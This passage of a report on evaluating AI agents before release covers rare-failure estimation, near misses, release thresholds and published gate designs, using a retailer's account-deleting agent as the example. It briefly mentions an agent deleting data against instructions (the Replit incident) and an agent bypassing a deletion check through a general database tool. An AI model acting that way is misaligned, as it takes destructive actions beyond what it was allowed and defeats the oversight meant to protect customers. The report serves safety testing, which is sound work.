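A poorly chosen test distribution can make the result worse. Suppose the evaluator knows that impostors are dangerous and gives them 80% of the tests, and ambiguous requests only 0.1%. An ambiguous request then has a weight of 0.9, and the test probably includes just one. In about nine evaluations out of ten, no ambiguous request fails and the estimate is only about 50 per million. In most of the others, a single failure raises it to about 950. The estimates are correct on average, but most are much too low, and the 400 or so failures in each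 evaluation make them look reliable.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on rare events whose probabilities they could check. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token, a word or part of a word, as the next in the text. For each model and kind of text, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

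One version of importance sampling measures how much each input token tends to raise the chance of the target, then makes the tokens that raise it more common, treating every position separately. A second version changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that make the target more likely, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter. In tests, the first version did better on the smaller models and the second did better on the larger ones.

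Both versions beat two methods that don't search for failures. The better of these two records the model's internal state for many random inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this produces about four billion artificial states, some of which lead to the target token. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search, because importance sampling fails if the search finds no failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate.

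An agent can also fail because its output varies by chance, even when the request stays the same. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to this variation. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, generate text with the copy, and weight each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

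The weight for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so if the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 50 tokens, the weight is off by a factor of about 117. Training can also push the copy towards a few easily found ways of failing and make the others even rarer. As in the example with impostors, the sampled weights may then look stable while the estimate leaves out most of the risk. The researchers add a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original, but they acknowledge that it's impossible to tell from the observed weights whether some way of failing is missing.

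They tested 319 events on two older models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. For events with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in the longest GPT-2 texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. The method reduced computation by an average factor of about 950, even after counting the computation used to train the copy.

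The savings shrank when the event required three tokens in any order. At best, the method reduced total computation 11-fold, and for the most common of these combinations, training raised the total to about 146 times that of plain sampling. Yang and colleagues also describe an earlier method for estimating the rate of harmful answers, which reduced the number of samples 10- to 20-fold at probabilities around one in 10,000. The largest savings therefore come from artificial events that are easy to verify.

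### Splitting runs that approach a failure

Many grave failures happen in stages. Suppose a wrong deletion requires the agent to open the wrong customer's record, then not notice when it reads the name back, and then receive a careless confirmation from the customer. If each stage has a probability of one in 100 once the previous one has happened, the whole failure has a probability of

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

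Splitting methods estimate these larger probabilities one at a time. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, of which about ten open the wrong record. It saves those ten at that point and continues each of them 100 times with fresh randomness. About ten of these continuations get past the name check, and the evaluator saves those and continues each another 100 times. After 3,000 partial runs, it has about ten complete failures. Ordinary testing would need about ten million full runs to find as many. Continuations of the same saved run share a history, so ten failures that all descend from one saved run are weaker evidence than ten separate ones.

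Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble sampling, also works when the stages are less clear. It generates many texts side by side and pauses at set points to group those that seem similar. It then copies or drops texts until each group is about the same size, keeping each group's total weight unchanged. For example, 100 partial texts start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look as if they may turn toxic. The method replaces these two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It cuts the other 98 to 50 texts that share the remaining 0.98. If five of the copies made from the first two turn toxic and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

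The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the texts, but bad groups make it less precise. The researchers tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, about one continuation in 80,000 was toxic. When they grouped the partial stories first by the model's internal state and later by a toxicity score, the best version needed a little less than half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout took more than twice as many samples as plain sampling, because the score early in a story is a poor predictor of how the story will end. Random grouping performed even worse.

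Even with the best version, the spread between repeated estimates from 14,336 samples was larger than the probability itself. The reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its standard error is about 28%. The experiment therefore can't show that any version is accurate to within a few per cent.

The team also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, on requests for harmful content. In three categories, the method's average estimates differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%, closer than those of two competing methods. But the reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for ordinary sampling to measure.

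Samples from the Weighted Ensemble method also remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the stories, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. The competing methods had concentrated on the original event, and their estimates were about 60% too low, while the Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A retailer could likewise reuse its runs if it later decided to count a leaked order history as a grave failure.

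### Judging estimates that differ by factors of ten

Rare-event estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, and underestimates have different consequences from overestimates. If a retailer's agent makes ten wrong deletions per million requests, an estimate of one may lead the retailer to release a dangerous agent, while an estimate of 100 may lead it to waste weeks on extra safeguards.

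The loss function that Wu and Hilton used to score their methods treats the two mistakes unequally. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever the search finds no failure. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which an evaluator with a real agent wouldn't have.

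Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They use it to compare the earlier methods with their new method, which applies splitting to the model's internal states instead of its texts.

The ranking depended on how heavily the penalty weighted underestimates relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, the new method came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method came first because its estimates tend to be too high. A retailer estimating the risk of a wrong deletion might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but it should choose the penalty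 before it sees which method's estimate would allow a release.

Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest events. At a probability of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion runs behind them produce only about four examples, so the standard error is about 48% of the estimate. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate. Some of the internal states their method finds may not correspond to any text a person could write.

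### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Every method so far works only if testing finds a failure or comes close to one. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to forecast failures that no test produced. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to the risk of individual queries. A model may refuse a query on one attempt and give a harmful answer on the thousandth. They call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A large deployment includes more queries than any test, so its riskiest query is likely to have a higher elicitation probability than any query in the test.

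The method has three steps:

1. The evaluator measures the elicitation probability of each test query.
2. It takes the ten highest values and fits a line that relates them, on a transformed scale, to how rare such values are among the queries.
3. It extends the line to the size of the deployment.

On the transformed scale, a straight line means that the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of 10^−2.67, or about one in 460, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 is 10^−1.78, or about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have shown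 no failure, although a larger deployment would include queries that fail quite often.

The researchers tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured a model's probability of producing a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that probability is easy to compute.

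The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some were very far off. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed values of all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they make a developer wrongly confident.

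Because the line depends on only ten values, a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it accounts for more users but not for new kinds of request. The retailer's 30 deletion tasks are too few, because the ten riskiest would be a third of the set and would show little about the extreme end. Jones and colleagues forecast from at least 100 queries.

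### From short texts to agents with tools

Most of this evidence concerns single pieces of text:

| Study | What varied | What counted as the rare event | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random input text | One particular next token | Internal states and gradients |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's output for a fixed prompt | Particular tokens, or profanity, in up to 50 tokens | Ability to retrain a copy |
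| Liu and colleagues | The model's output for a fixed prompt | A toxic story or a harmful answer | Partial outputs, and internal states for the best results |
| Parulekar and Liu | Random input text | One particular next token | Internal states |
| Jones and colleagues | Queries | Mostly a specific harmful sentence or keyword | Probability of a given text |

None of these experiments took an agent through a long task with real or simulated tools. Length is an obstacle for importance sampling on the model's output because, over 5,000 tokens, a 0.1% difference per token between the original and the altered copy can compound to a factor of about 150. The agent's path also depends on what the customer says and the database returns, and an altered agent will get different responses.

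A retailer that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it or read its internal states. It can still create dangerous conditions and reweight the results, because it controls the test cases. It can also split runs at recognizable stages if its test environment can save the conversation and database together and restore both exactly. If it restores only the conversation, a copy may start with an account that another copy has already deleted.

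Splitting and testing under dangerous conditions also produce few enough trials for people to read every suspected failure, which helps because most flags for rare failures are false.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which the agent was about to cause serious harm but a control, a person or luck prevented it. For example, the agent may call the deletion tool for the wrong account, and a check may block the call. The evaluator already lists these blocked attempts separately from the severity grades.

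Near misses are more common than the harm itself, so a change in their rate shows up much sooner. Suppose the agent attempts 40 wrong deletions in 100,000 deletion requests, and the check blocks all of them. If a new version attempts 80, the increase is clear, whereas a doubling of completed wrong deletions from an average of 0.4 to 0.8 would be too small to detect. Each near miss also leaves a log that an engineer can read to find the cause.

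They can also support an estimate. If the retailer sends the check 300 wrong deletion calls and the check blocks them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. At that bound, with 40 attempted wrong deletions per 100,000 deletion requests, about four per million requests would get through. Direct testing would need about 750,000 deletion requests without a failure to support the same figure.

The calculation assumes that the check catches the agent's real mistakes as reliably as the ones in the test. Suppose the check compares the account number in the tool call with the number in the agent's notes. It will block all 300 test calls if they contain random wrong numbers. But if the agent confused two customers at the start of the conversation, its notes and its tool call contain the same wrong number, and the check lets the deletion through. Multiplying the two rates then wrongly treats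 the agent's mistake and the check's failure as independent, which is the error Butler and Finelli warned about.

Near misses and serious failures may also have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker found that the company had taken its improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Measures that prevent slips and falls do little to prevent explosions. Likewise, the retailer might eliminate 35 of the 40 blocked attempts by correcting how the agent reads mistyped account numbers, but the agent would still confuse one customer with another just as often in ways the check can't catch.

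The retailer should therefore sort near misses by cause and compare those causes with the causes of any completed failures. A low count of near misses may mean only that the software doesn't record blocked calls, or that the agent is bypassing the check, for example by using a general database tool that can delete the same record.

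## Setting thresholds and making the release decision

Deciding whether to release an agent requires both an estimate of how often it erases the wrong account and a maximum acceptable rate. Someone has to set that maximum, preferably before the test results are known.

### Deriving a threshold from tolerable harm

Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million requests a month, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are deletions. The manager responsible for customer accounts decides that the retailer can accept two wrongly erased accounts a month, about as many as its staff used to erase by mistake. The tolerable rate is then 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. The retailer would need 1,497 trials without a wrongful deletion to show with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is below 0.2%. It has 30 deletion tasks, and even if the agent made no wrongful deletions on any of them, that result would be compatible with 95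 wrongly erased accounts a month.

The rule of three gives a shortcut for other segments:

clean trials needed ≈ 3 × (tasks per month) / (tolerable failures per month).

If the shop can accept 45 wrongly paid refunds among 9,000 a month, it needs about 600 clean refund trials, and it has 70.

A rate of 0.2% means an average of two wrongful deletions a month, with five or more in about one month in twenty. If the manager meant that a month should almost never bring more than two, the average has to be about 0.8 a month, and showing that takes about 3,700 trials with no wrongful deletions. The limit also depends on traffic. If deletion requests double, keeping the average at two requires a rate of 0.1%, so an unchanged agent can exceed the limit.

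### Targets in safety engineering

Engineers in older fields also set stricter limits for worse outcomes. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, distinguishes five classes of aircraft system failure, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The European regulator's text, which the training company Sofema (2024) reproduces, sets the limit for a catastrophic failure at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. The usual limits for less severe failures are 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

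The aviation figure also comes from a tolerable level of harm. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. The retailer should divide its allowance in the same way. If the limit is two wrongly erased accounts a month from all causes, confusing one account with another must cause fewer than that.

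Industrial safety has a different scale. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions, such as a system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. The limits depend on how often the function has to act. The instrument maker PR electronics lists them in a reference poster:

| Level | Rarely needed: probability of failure each time | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
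|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For rarely needed functions, SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁴. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as 10⁻⁵, which is the bottom of the SIL 4 band. For a function that has to act 1,000 times a month, a probability of 10⁻⁴ means one failure in ten months, and 10⁻⁵ means one in about eight years.

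The aviation limits apply to a failure of the aircraft's systems and its effect, while a SIL applies to the protection that stands between a fault and an accident, so a SIL better suits an agent with an approval step. The new version erased the wrong account in two of 30 trials, which would be about 67 accounts a month. To reduce that to two, the staff who approve deletions may miss no more than 3% of the wrong ones, which is SIL 1 performance. The retailer could test this by slipping 99 wrong proposals into the approvers' queue and seeing whether they catch them all. If the agent's error rate is at its upper bound of 19.5%, the staff may miss only about 1%, and testing that takes 299 planted proposals. Either test is much smaller than one with 1,497 deletion tasks, but it has to include the confusing cases that both the agent and a person are likely to get wrong.

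Aircraft designers must also assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and make sure that the failure isn't catastrophic by itself. An older European text, JAA's *AMJ 25.1309*, adds that a single protective technique, such as a backup system, is seldom adequate. The retailer likewise has reason to assume that the agent will eventually try to delete the wrong account, whatever its test results.

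### Three kinds of rule

An absolute threshold sets a limit that doesn't depend on how any other version of the agent performs, such as requiring the upper confidence bound on the rate of wrongful deletions to be below 0.2%. It is the only rule that follows directly from how much harm is tolerable. However, it needs a lot of evidence and, like any strict test, can reject many good agents.

A no-worse-than-before rule compares the new version with the old one and allows it to be worse by up to a stated margin. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) uses a default margin of three percentage points for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The rule can be applied leniently, blocking the release only if the test finds a statistically significant drop, or strictly, allowing the release only if the test rules out a drop larger than the margin. The retailer's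 score on deletions fell by 16.7 points with a p-value of 0.10, which passes the lenient version of the rule but clearly fails the strict one.

The strict rule requires more tests than the retailer has. If both versions have a true pass rate of 96.7% on deletions, the retailer needs about 440 tasks per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point drop (fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones). The three-point margin is also generous for this segment, since at 1,000 deletions a month it allows 30 more failures.

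Even a strict no-worse rule allows the old version's faults to persist. If the old version erases the wrong account in 3% of deletions, a new version with the same error rate passes. Small losses can also add up. If each of five successive versions is three points worse than the one before, each is within the margin, but the last is 15 points worse than the original. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version prevents this.

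The zero margin that Rabanser and colleagues apply to safety works badly with small samples. If two versions have the same true failure rate of one in 30 and each runs 30 tasks, the new one will fail more tasks than the old one about 35% of the time.

The remaining kind of rule blocks the release after any critical failure, such as a single wrongly erased account. It prevents good results elsewhere from compensating for a serious harm, and it needs no statistics. But a smaller test is easier to pass, so a developer could satisfy the rule by testing less. An agent that erases the wrong account in 2% of deletions has an 82% chance of completing ten deletion tests without a critical failure, a 55% chance with 30 tests and a 5% chance with 150. The rule therefore has to specify a minimum number of distinct tasks, and a run without critical failures on fewer tasks should count as inconclusive.

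The three rules work best together. The retailer could require no wrongful deletions in at least 1,497 trials. For routine segments, where a failure does little harm and the old version is a reasonable standard, the strict no-worse rule is enough.

### Rules that cover many segments

With several segments, the chance of a wrong release decision depends on how the gate combines their results. If the gate requires each segment's test to show, at 95% confidence, that the agent meets that segment's limit, an agent that misses the limit in one segment has at most a 5% chance of being released. This holds however many segments there are, because the agent must still pass the test for that segment, so no statistical correction for the number of segments is necessary.

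Requiring a pass in every segment can reject good agents. An agent that meets its limits comfortably enough to have a 90% chance of passing in each of ten segments has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. To have a 90% chance overall, it needs about a 99% chance in each, which takes roughly 80% more tests per segment. This is a reason to require a pass in only a few segments, chosen by how much harm failures in them could do.

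If the gate instead blocks the release after a significant drop in any segment, the errors go the other way. With 20 unchanged segments and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, at least one will raise an alarm 64% of the time. (Both this figure and the 35% assume that the segments' results are independent.)

*AgentAssay* limits false alarms with the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which lowers the cutoff for significance according to the number of comparisons. With four segments, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, or 0.0125, before the gate flags anything. For the retailer, a one-sided test, which checks only for declines, gives p-values of 0.023 for refunds and 0.051 for deletions. The gate therefore flags nothing, although it would have flagged refunds without the correction.

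Such a correction makes sense for routine segments, where a false alarm delays a useful improvement and a missed decline does little harm. In a high-consequence segment, the retailer should accept the extra false alarms or use the stricter rule, which requires evidence that the agent's performance in that segment is acceptable.

### Repeated attempts at the same test

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a 299-trial test without a failure. If its developer runs the test ten times on fresh tasks and releases the agent after any run without a failure, the unchanged agent has about a 40% chance of being released.

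Developers can end up retesting an agent until it passes, even if they don't mean to cheat. A team may blame a failed run on a network fault and start again, or test ten versions of the agent's instructions and release the one that passes. If the ten versions are equally unreliable, choosing the one that passes is the same as retesting a single version until it passes.

The simplest remedy is to record every attempt and count all the trials on the same version together. A team that expects several attempts can also require more trials without a failure in each one. If it requires 528 instead of 299, an agent that fails 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, the same as its chance of passing a single attempt with 299. If an engineer has fixed a real fault between attempts, the old version's results no longer count against the new one, but the repaired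 agent needs fresh tasks, because the fix may work only for the tasks that revealed the fault. If the team discards a run for technical reasons, it should keep the run in the record and write down the reason before it knows how many trials failed.

### Published gate designs

Three designs from 2026 turn test results into release decisions. The evidence that any of them makes better decisions is still thin.

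#### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay*, published in March, gives each test scenario one of three verdicts. Against a fixed threshold, a scenario passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, a scenario in which the agent succeeds in 90% of trials is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and passes after 200.

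When compared with an earlier version, a scenario fails if the drop in performance is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. It passes only if there is no significant drop and there were enough trials to detect one. The gate blocks the release if any scenario fails. It allows the release if all scenarios pass and the tests' coverage is adequate, and it sends all other cases to a person.

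With a minimum drop of ten points and the correction for four segments, the retailer's refunds and deletions would both be inconclusive. Order changes would also be inconclusive, even though they improved, because the paper's formula requires about 270 tasks per version to detect a fall from 85% to 75%, and the retailer has 200. A person would therefore make the decision, which is better than an automatic pass. But a person who saw only the overall verdict wouldn't know that refunds and deletions got worse while order changes got better.

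The paper recommends at most 30 trials per scenario in routine use and describes this as enough to detect a 15-point drop, but its own formula gives about 79 trials per version for a drop from 95% to 80%.

The experiments covered five models and three kinds of agent in 7,605 trials. Every model passed every trial, so the experiments didn't test how the gate responds to a drop in the pass rate. According to the paper, a separate method that compares patterns such as tool use and answer length detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, but none of those changes made an agent fail. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

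#### The ProofAgent Index

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, July 2026) proposes a readiness score for agents. It is the geometric mean of four scores from 0 to 100, which rate the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organization's control over it. One low score therefore lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. Certain findings, such as a critical safety failure or a prohibited use, trigger a hard block that caps the score at 64, just below the 65 needed for a qualified release. Missing evidence also blocks a release. A blocked agent's report gives the score with and without the cap, so that its developers can see whether a new version has improved.

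Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations of healthcare and finance agents. He calculated each agent's score from 25 test turns, then gave it an exam of ten different turns. The AUC was 0.98, so an agent that failed the exam almost always had a lower score than one that passed. However, the test was small, with eight failures and four passes, and Bousetouane works for the company behind the index.

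The test also provides no evidence that the hard blocks help. All six blocked configurations already scored below 57, so the cap changed none of the scores. The paper reports an AUC of 0.97 without the cap and 0.98 with it, but the AUC calculated from its list of scores is 0.98 in both cases.

A combined score can hide bad behaviour. A healthcare agent with a weak model scored only 52 for behaviour but 92 or 93 on the other three measures, and its total of 80 qualified it for release "with caveats". It failed the exam, while another agent with the same total passed. Good documentation had raised the failing agent's total, so the retailer should require a minimum score for behaviour whatever the total.

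#### AGO AI Quality Gate

Zeloni and colleagues describe a release gate that an Italian consulting firm uses to assess its clients' document-based question-answering systems. Each test case ends in one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. A critical failure, such as exposing personal data or using the wrong version of a document, always blocks the release, even if someone mistakenly configured that check as informational. If the model that grades the answers returns a malformed score, a person reviews the case, so the gate never counts missing evidence as a pass.

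A separate statistical check estimates the probability that the new version is worse than the old one by more than the three-point margin. The gate's stricter setting sends a release to manual review at a probability of 40% and blocks it at 80%. The researchers ran this check on simulated results, 1,000 times for each of several sample sizes. They compared it with a naive rule that promotes any version whose observed pass rate is no more than three points below the old version's. In the table, a worse version has a true pass rate five points lower than the old version's in every category, and a better one has a rate five points higher.

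| Test cases | Worse versions promoted, naive rule | Worse versions promoted, AGO | Unchanged versions held back, AGO | Better versions promoted, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 30.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

Even with 200 cases, the check promoted more than one in five of the worse versions. A more lenient setting, with manual review starting at 50%, promoted between 29.8% and 43.9% of them, sometimes more than the naive rule did. Most of the difficulty comes from small samples, because a five-point drop is hard to detect with 200 cases under any rule.

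The check also compares one weighted rate for the whole test set, so it can mask a decline in a small segment. For the retailer, the probability that the new version's overall rate is more than three points worse is practically zero, so the check would promote the new version. When calculated separately for refunds and deletions, the probability is above 90% in each, high enough to block the release. Zeloni and colleagues report an interval for each category and suggest separate margins as an extension, but they simulated only the overall comparison. In their design, the rule about critical failures would have to stop the retailer's release, but they didn't test that rule together with the statistical check.

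### The retailer's decision

The retailer can release the new version for some segments and not others. The next table applies the strict no-worse rule, with a three-point margin, to each segment. The middle column gives the largest drop still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. The figures for refunds and deletions are approximate because those samples are small.

| Segment | Observed change (points) | Largest plausible drop (points) | Decision |
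|---|---|---|---|
| Information requests | +6.0 | None | Release the new version |
| Reversible order changes | +5.0 | 0.4 | Release the new version |
| Refunds | −11.4 | About 20 | Keep the old version; staff approve refunds over $1,000 |
| Account deletions | −16.7 | About 30 | Keep the old version; staff approve every deletion |

The split is better than either version alone. If the test results carry over to real use, it would fail about 45,400 requests a month, compared with 103,900 for the old version and 46,600 for the new one. Using the earlier costs, its expected loss is 0.117 per request, compared with 0.193 for the old version and 0.252 for the new one. The split remains the best option whatever the disputed cost of a failed deletion, because each segment gets the version that handled it better.

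Keeping the old version for deletions doesn't make them safe, however. It was tested on the same 30 tasks, and if its one failure was a wrong deletion, its estimated rate is 33 wrongly erased accounts a month, against a limit of two. Staff therefore have to approve deletions whichever version prepares them. At five minutes each, 1,000 approvals take about 83 hours a month. Approving all 9,000 refunds would take 750 hours, so the retailer requires approval only for refund amounts classed as grave on its severity scale.

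Software has to enforce the split, because an instruction not to delete accounts is weak protection, as the Replit incident showed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, describes giving each tool the fewest permissions it needs, checking permissions when the agent acts, and letting people approve actions or take over. The new version should therefore have no access to the refund and deletion tools, or to any general database tool that could do the same. When a customer asks for a refund or a deletion, it can only hand over the conversation.

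The handover combines the two versions into a system that nobody has tested. If the new version has mistaken one customer for another, it may pass the wrong account number to the old one. The old version should identify the customer again from the login. Before the release, the retailer should test conversations that cross from one version to the other.

Requiring staff approval also produces the missing evidence. Suppose the retailer repairs and retests the new version, then lets it propose deletions for staff to approve or reject. Customers make about 1,500 deletion requests in a month and a half. If none of the repaired version's first 1,497 proposals names the wrong account, the retailer has met its target on real requests without letting the agent delete any account without approval. A second person should check a sample of the requests without seeing the agent's proposals, because an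 approver who sees the proposal first may simply agree with it.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of customers, then to more if nothing goes wrong. It works well for common failures. One per cent of the retailer's traffic for a week is about 2,300 requests, almost all of them information requests and order changes, so a large increase in failures among those would be visible.

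The same week would include only about two deletions. Even a month at 10% of traffic would include only about 100. If the agent erased the wrong account in 0.5% of deletions, the retailer would have a 61% chance of seeing no such error in that month, although about five customers a month would lose their accounts after full release. The length of a stage should therefore depend on the number of requests in each segment, not on days. For example, the retailer could give the new version more traffic after 2,000 order changes if the failure rate among them stays within its limit.

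Before the first stage, the retailer also has to decide what will stop the release and who can switch the agent off. Returning to the old version repairs a bad answer or a wrong order change, but it doesn't restore an erased account. Staging only limits how many people are harmed, so irreversible actions still need approval.

### Overrides and their records

Any gate will sometimes block a release the organization wants. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that tests used to decide on approval, wider use or rollback must leave an auditable record that includes the thresholds and grading rules. They also argue that engineers shouldn't be solely responsible for evaluation, because the thresholds reflect how much risk the organization accepts.

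The person with authority to override the gate should be accountable for any harm that results. At the retailer, that might be the head of customer service, who deals with customers whose accounts have disappeared. A product manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to accept too much risk. An override for a high-consequence segment could require two signatures, one from someone outside the team that built the agent.

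The record of an override should contain:

- the rule that blocked the release, and the results for the affected segment
- the reason for the exception, and the evidence that the decision-maker had
- the number of people whom the failure could harm before anyone stops it
- any added protection, such as staff approval
- the decision-maker's name and the date when the exception ends

The end date matters because a temporary exception easily becomes permanent. The retailer should also count its overrides. If managers override the rule for refunds in half of all releases, either the limit is wrong or nobody takes it seriously, and the retailer needs to find out which.

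Changing the threshold after a failed test is also an override. Zeloni and colleagues keep a version history of every threshold and save a copy of the settings and test cases with each run, so a reviewer can see whether someone relaxed a threshold between runs.

### Changes that require a new run

*AgentAssay* defines an agent as the combination of its instructions, tools, language model and the software that controls its steps. Changing any of these makes it a different agent, and the old results may not apply to it. The model's supplier can also change the model without notice. In the paper's opening example, an agent's accuracy in sorting support tickets falls from 93% to 71% after such an update. The retailer should use a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and regularly repeat a small set of tests in case the model changes anyway.

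An agent should be evaluated again after its instructions are edited, just as it should after a change of model. In a larger set of 10,000 adversarial test turns, Bousetouane compared agents with weak and strong instructions, tool descriptions and safeguards. The middle of his three models failed 49.8% of turns in the weak setup and 0.5% in the strong one. These turns were designed to provoke failures, so the results don't predict failure rates in real use, but the difference is far too large to treat a rewritten prompt as a minor change.

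How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a general rewrite of the instructions | The whole test set |
| New or changed tool | Every segment in which the agent could use it, and the handovers |
| Refund policy | The answer keys for refunds, then all refund tasks |
| Grading model | The check of the grader against people, then the grading of stored runs |
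| Traffic or mix of requests | The tolerable rates and weighted results; new trials only if the limits become stricter or the requests are of a new kind |

Zeloni and colleagues likewise consider their check of a grader invalid once the grading model changes. For a small edit, such as a corrected delivery time, the retailer could run all 100 refund and deletion tasks and a sample of the rest, because running those 100 takes little effort compared with the harm of wrongly erasing an account.

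### The case for discretion

Fixed rules can look more precise than they are. The retailer's limit of 0.2% comes from a manager's judgement that two lost accounts a month are acceptable and three are not, and nobody could justify drawing the line exactly there. European aviation guidance, reproduced on a second page from Sofema (2024), describes its numerical ranges as "aids to engineering judgment". IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of IEC 61508 on choosing a level, offers both quantitative and qualitative methods, and the choice between them depends on the circumstances.

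Rules also can't anticipate every situation. A test may fail because its answer key is wrong, or the old version may have a security hole that the new one closes. Blocking a release can also harm customers. If the retailer kept the old version for everything because two segments had failed, customers would have about 58,500 more failed requests a month than under the split. A simple gate would only block the release, but someone who understands the agent can see that the failures come from two tools and that removing those tools solves the problem.

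The argument against discretion is that people use it after they know the results, often with a deadline approaching. Almost any failure then seems excusable because the customer's message was unusual, the test was unfair, or a fix is nearly ready. With only two wrongful deletions in the test, two excuses are enough to make the segment look clean. A rule set before the test is valuable because nobody yet knows whom it will inconvenience.

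This objection applies more to some decisions than others. Discretion is safest when it makes a release more cautious, so anyone responsible for the agent should be able to delay a release without meeting a standard of proof. Inconclusive results also require discretion, because a fixed rule would give an arbitrary answer when evidence is lacking. For routine segments, a manager can weigh small losses against gains and correct a mistake later. The rule should be hardest to override when the harm would be irreversible. In the retailer's case, the manager could reasonably release the new version for order changes after 200 test tasks, even if a formula called for 270. But after two wrongful deletions in 30 trials, letting it delete accounts without approval should require a written exception from someone senior enough to answer to the customers who lose their accounts.

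## What developers reported by segment and what followed

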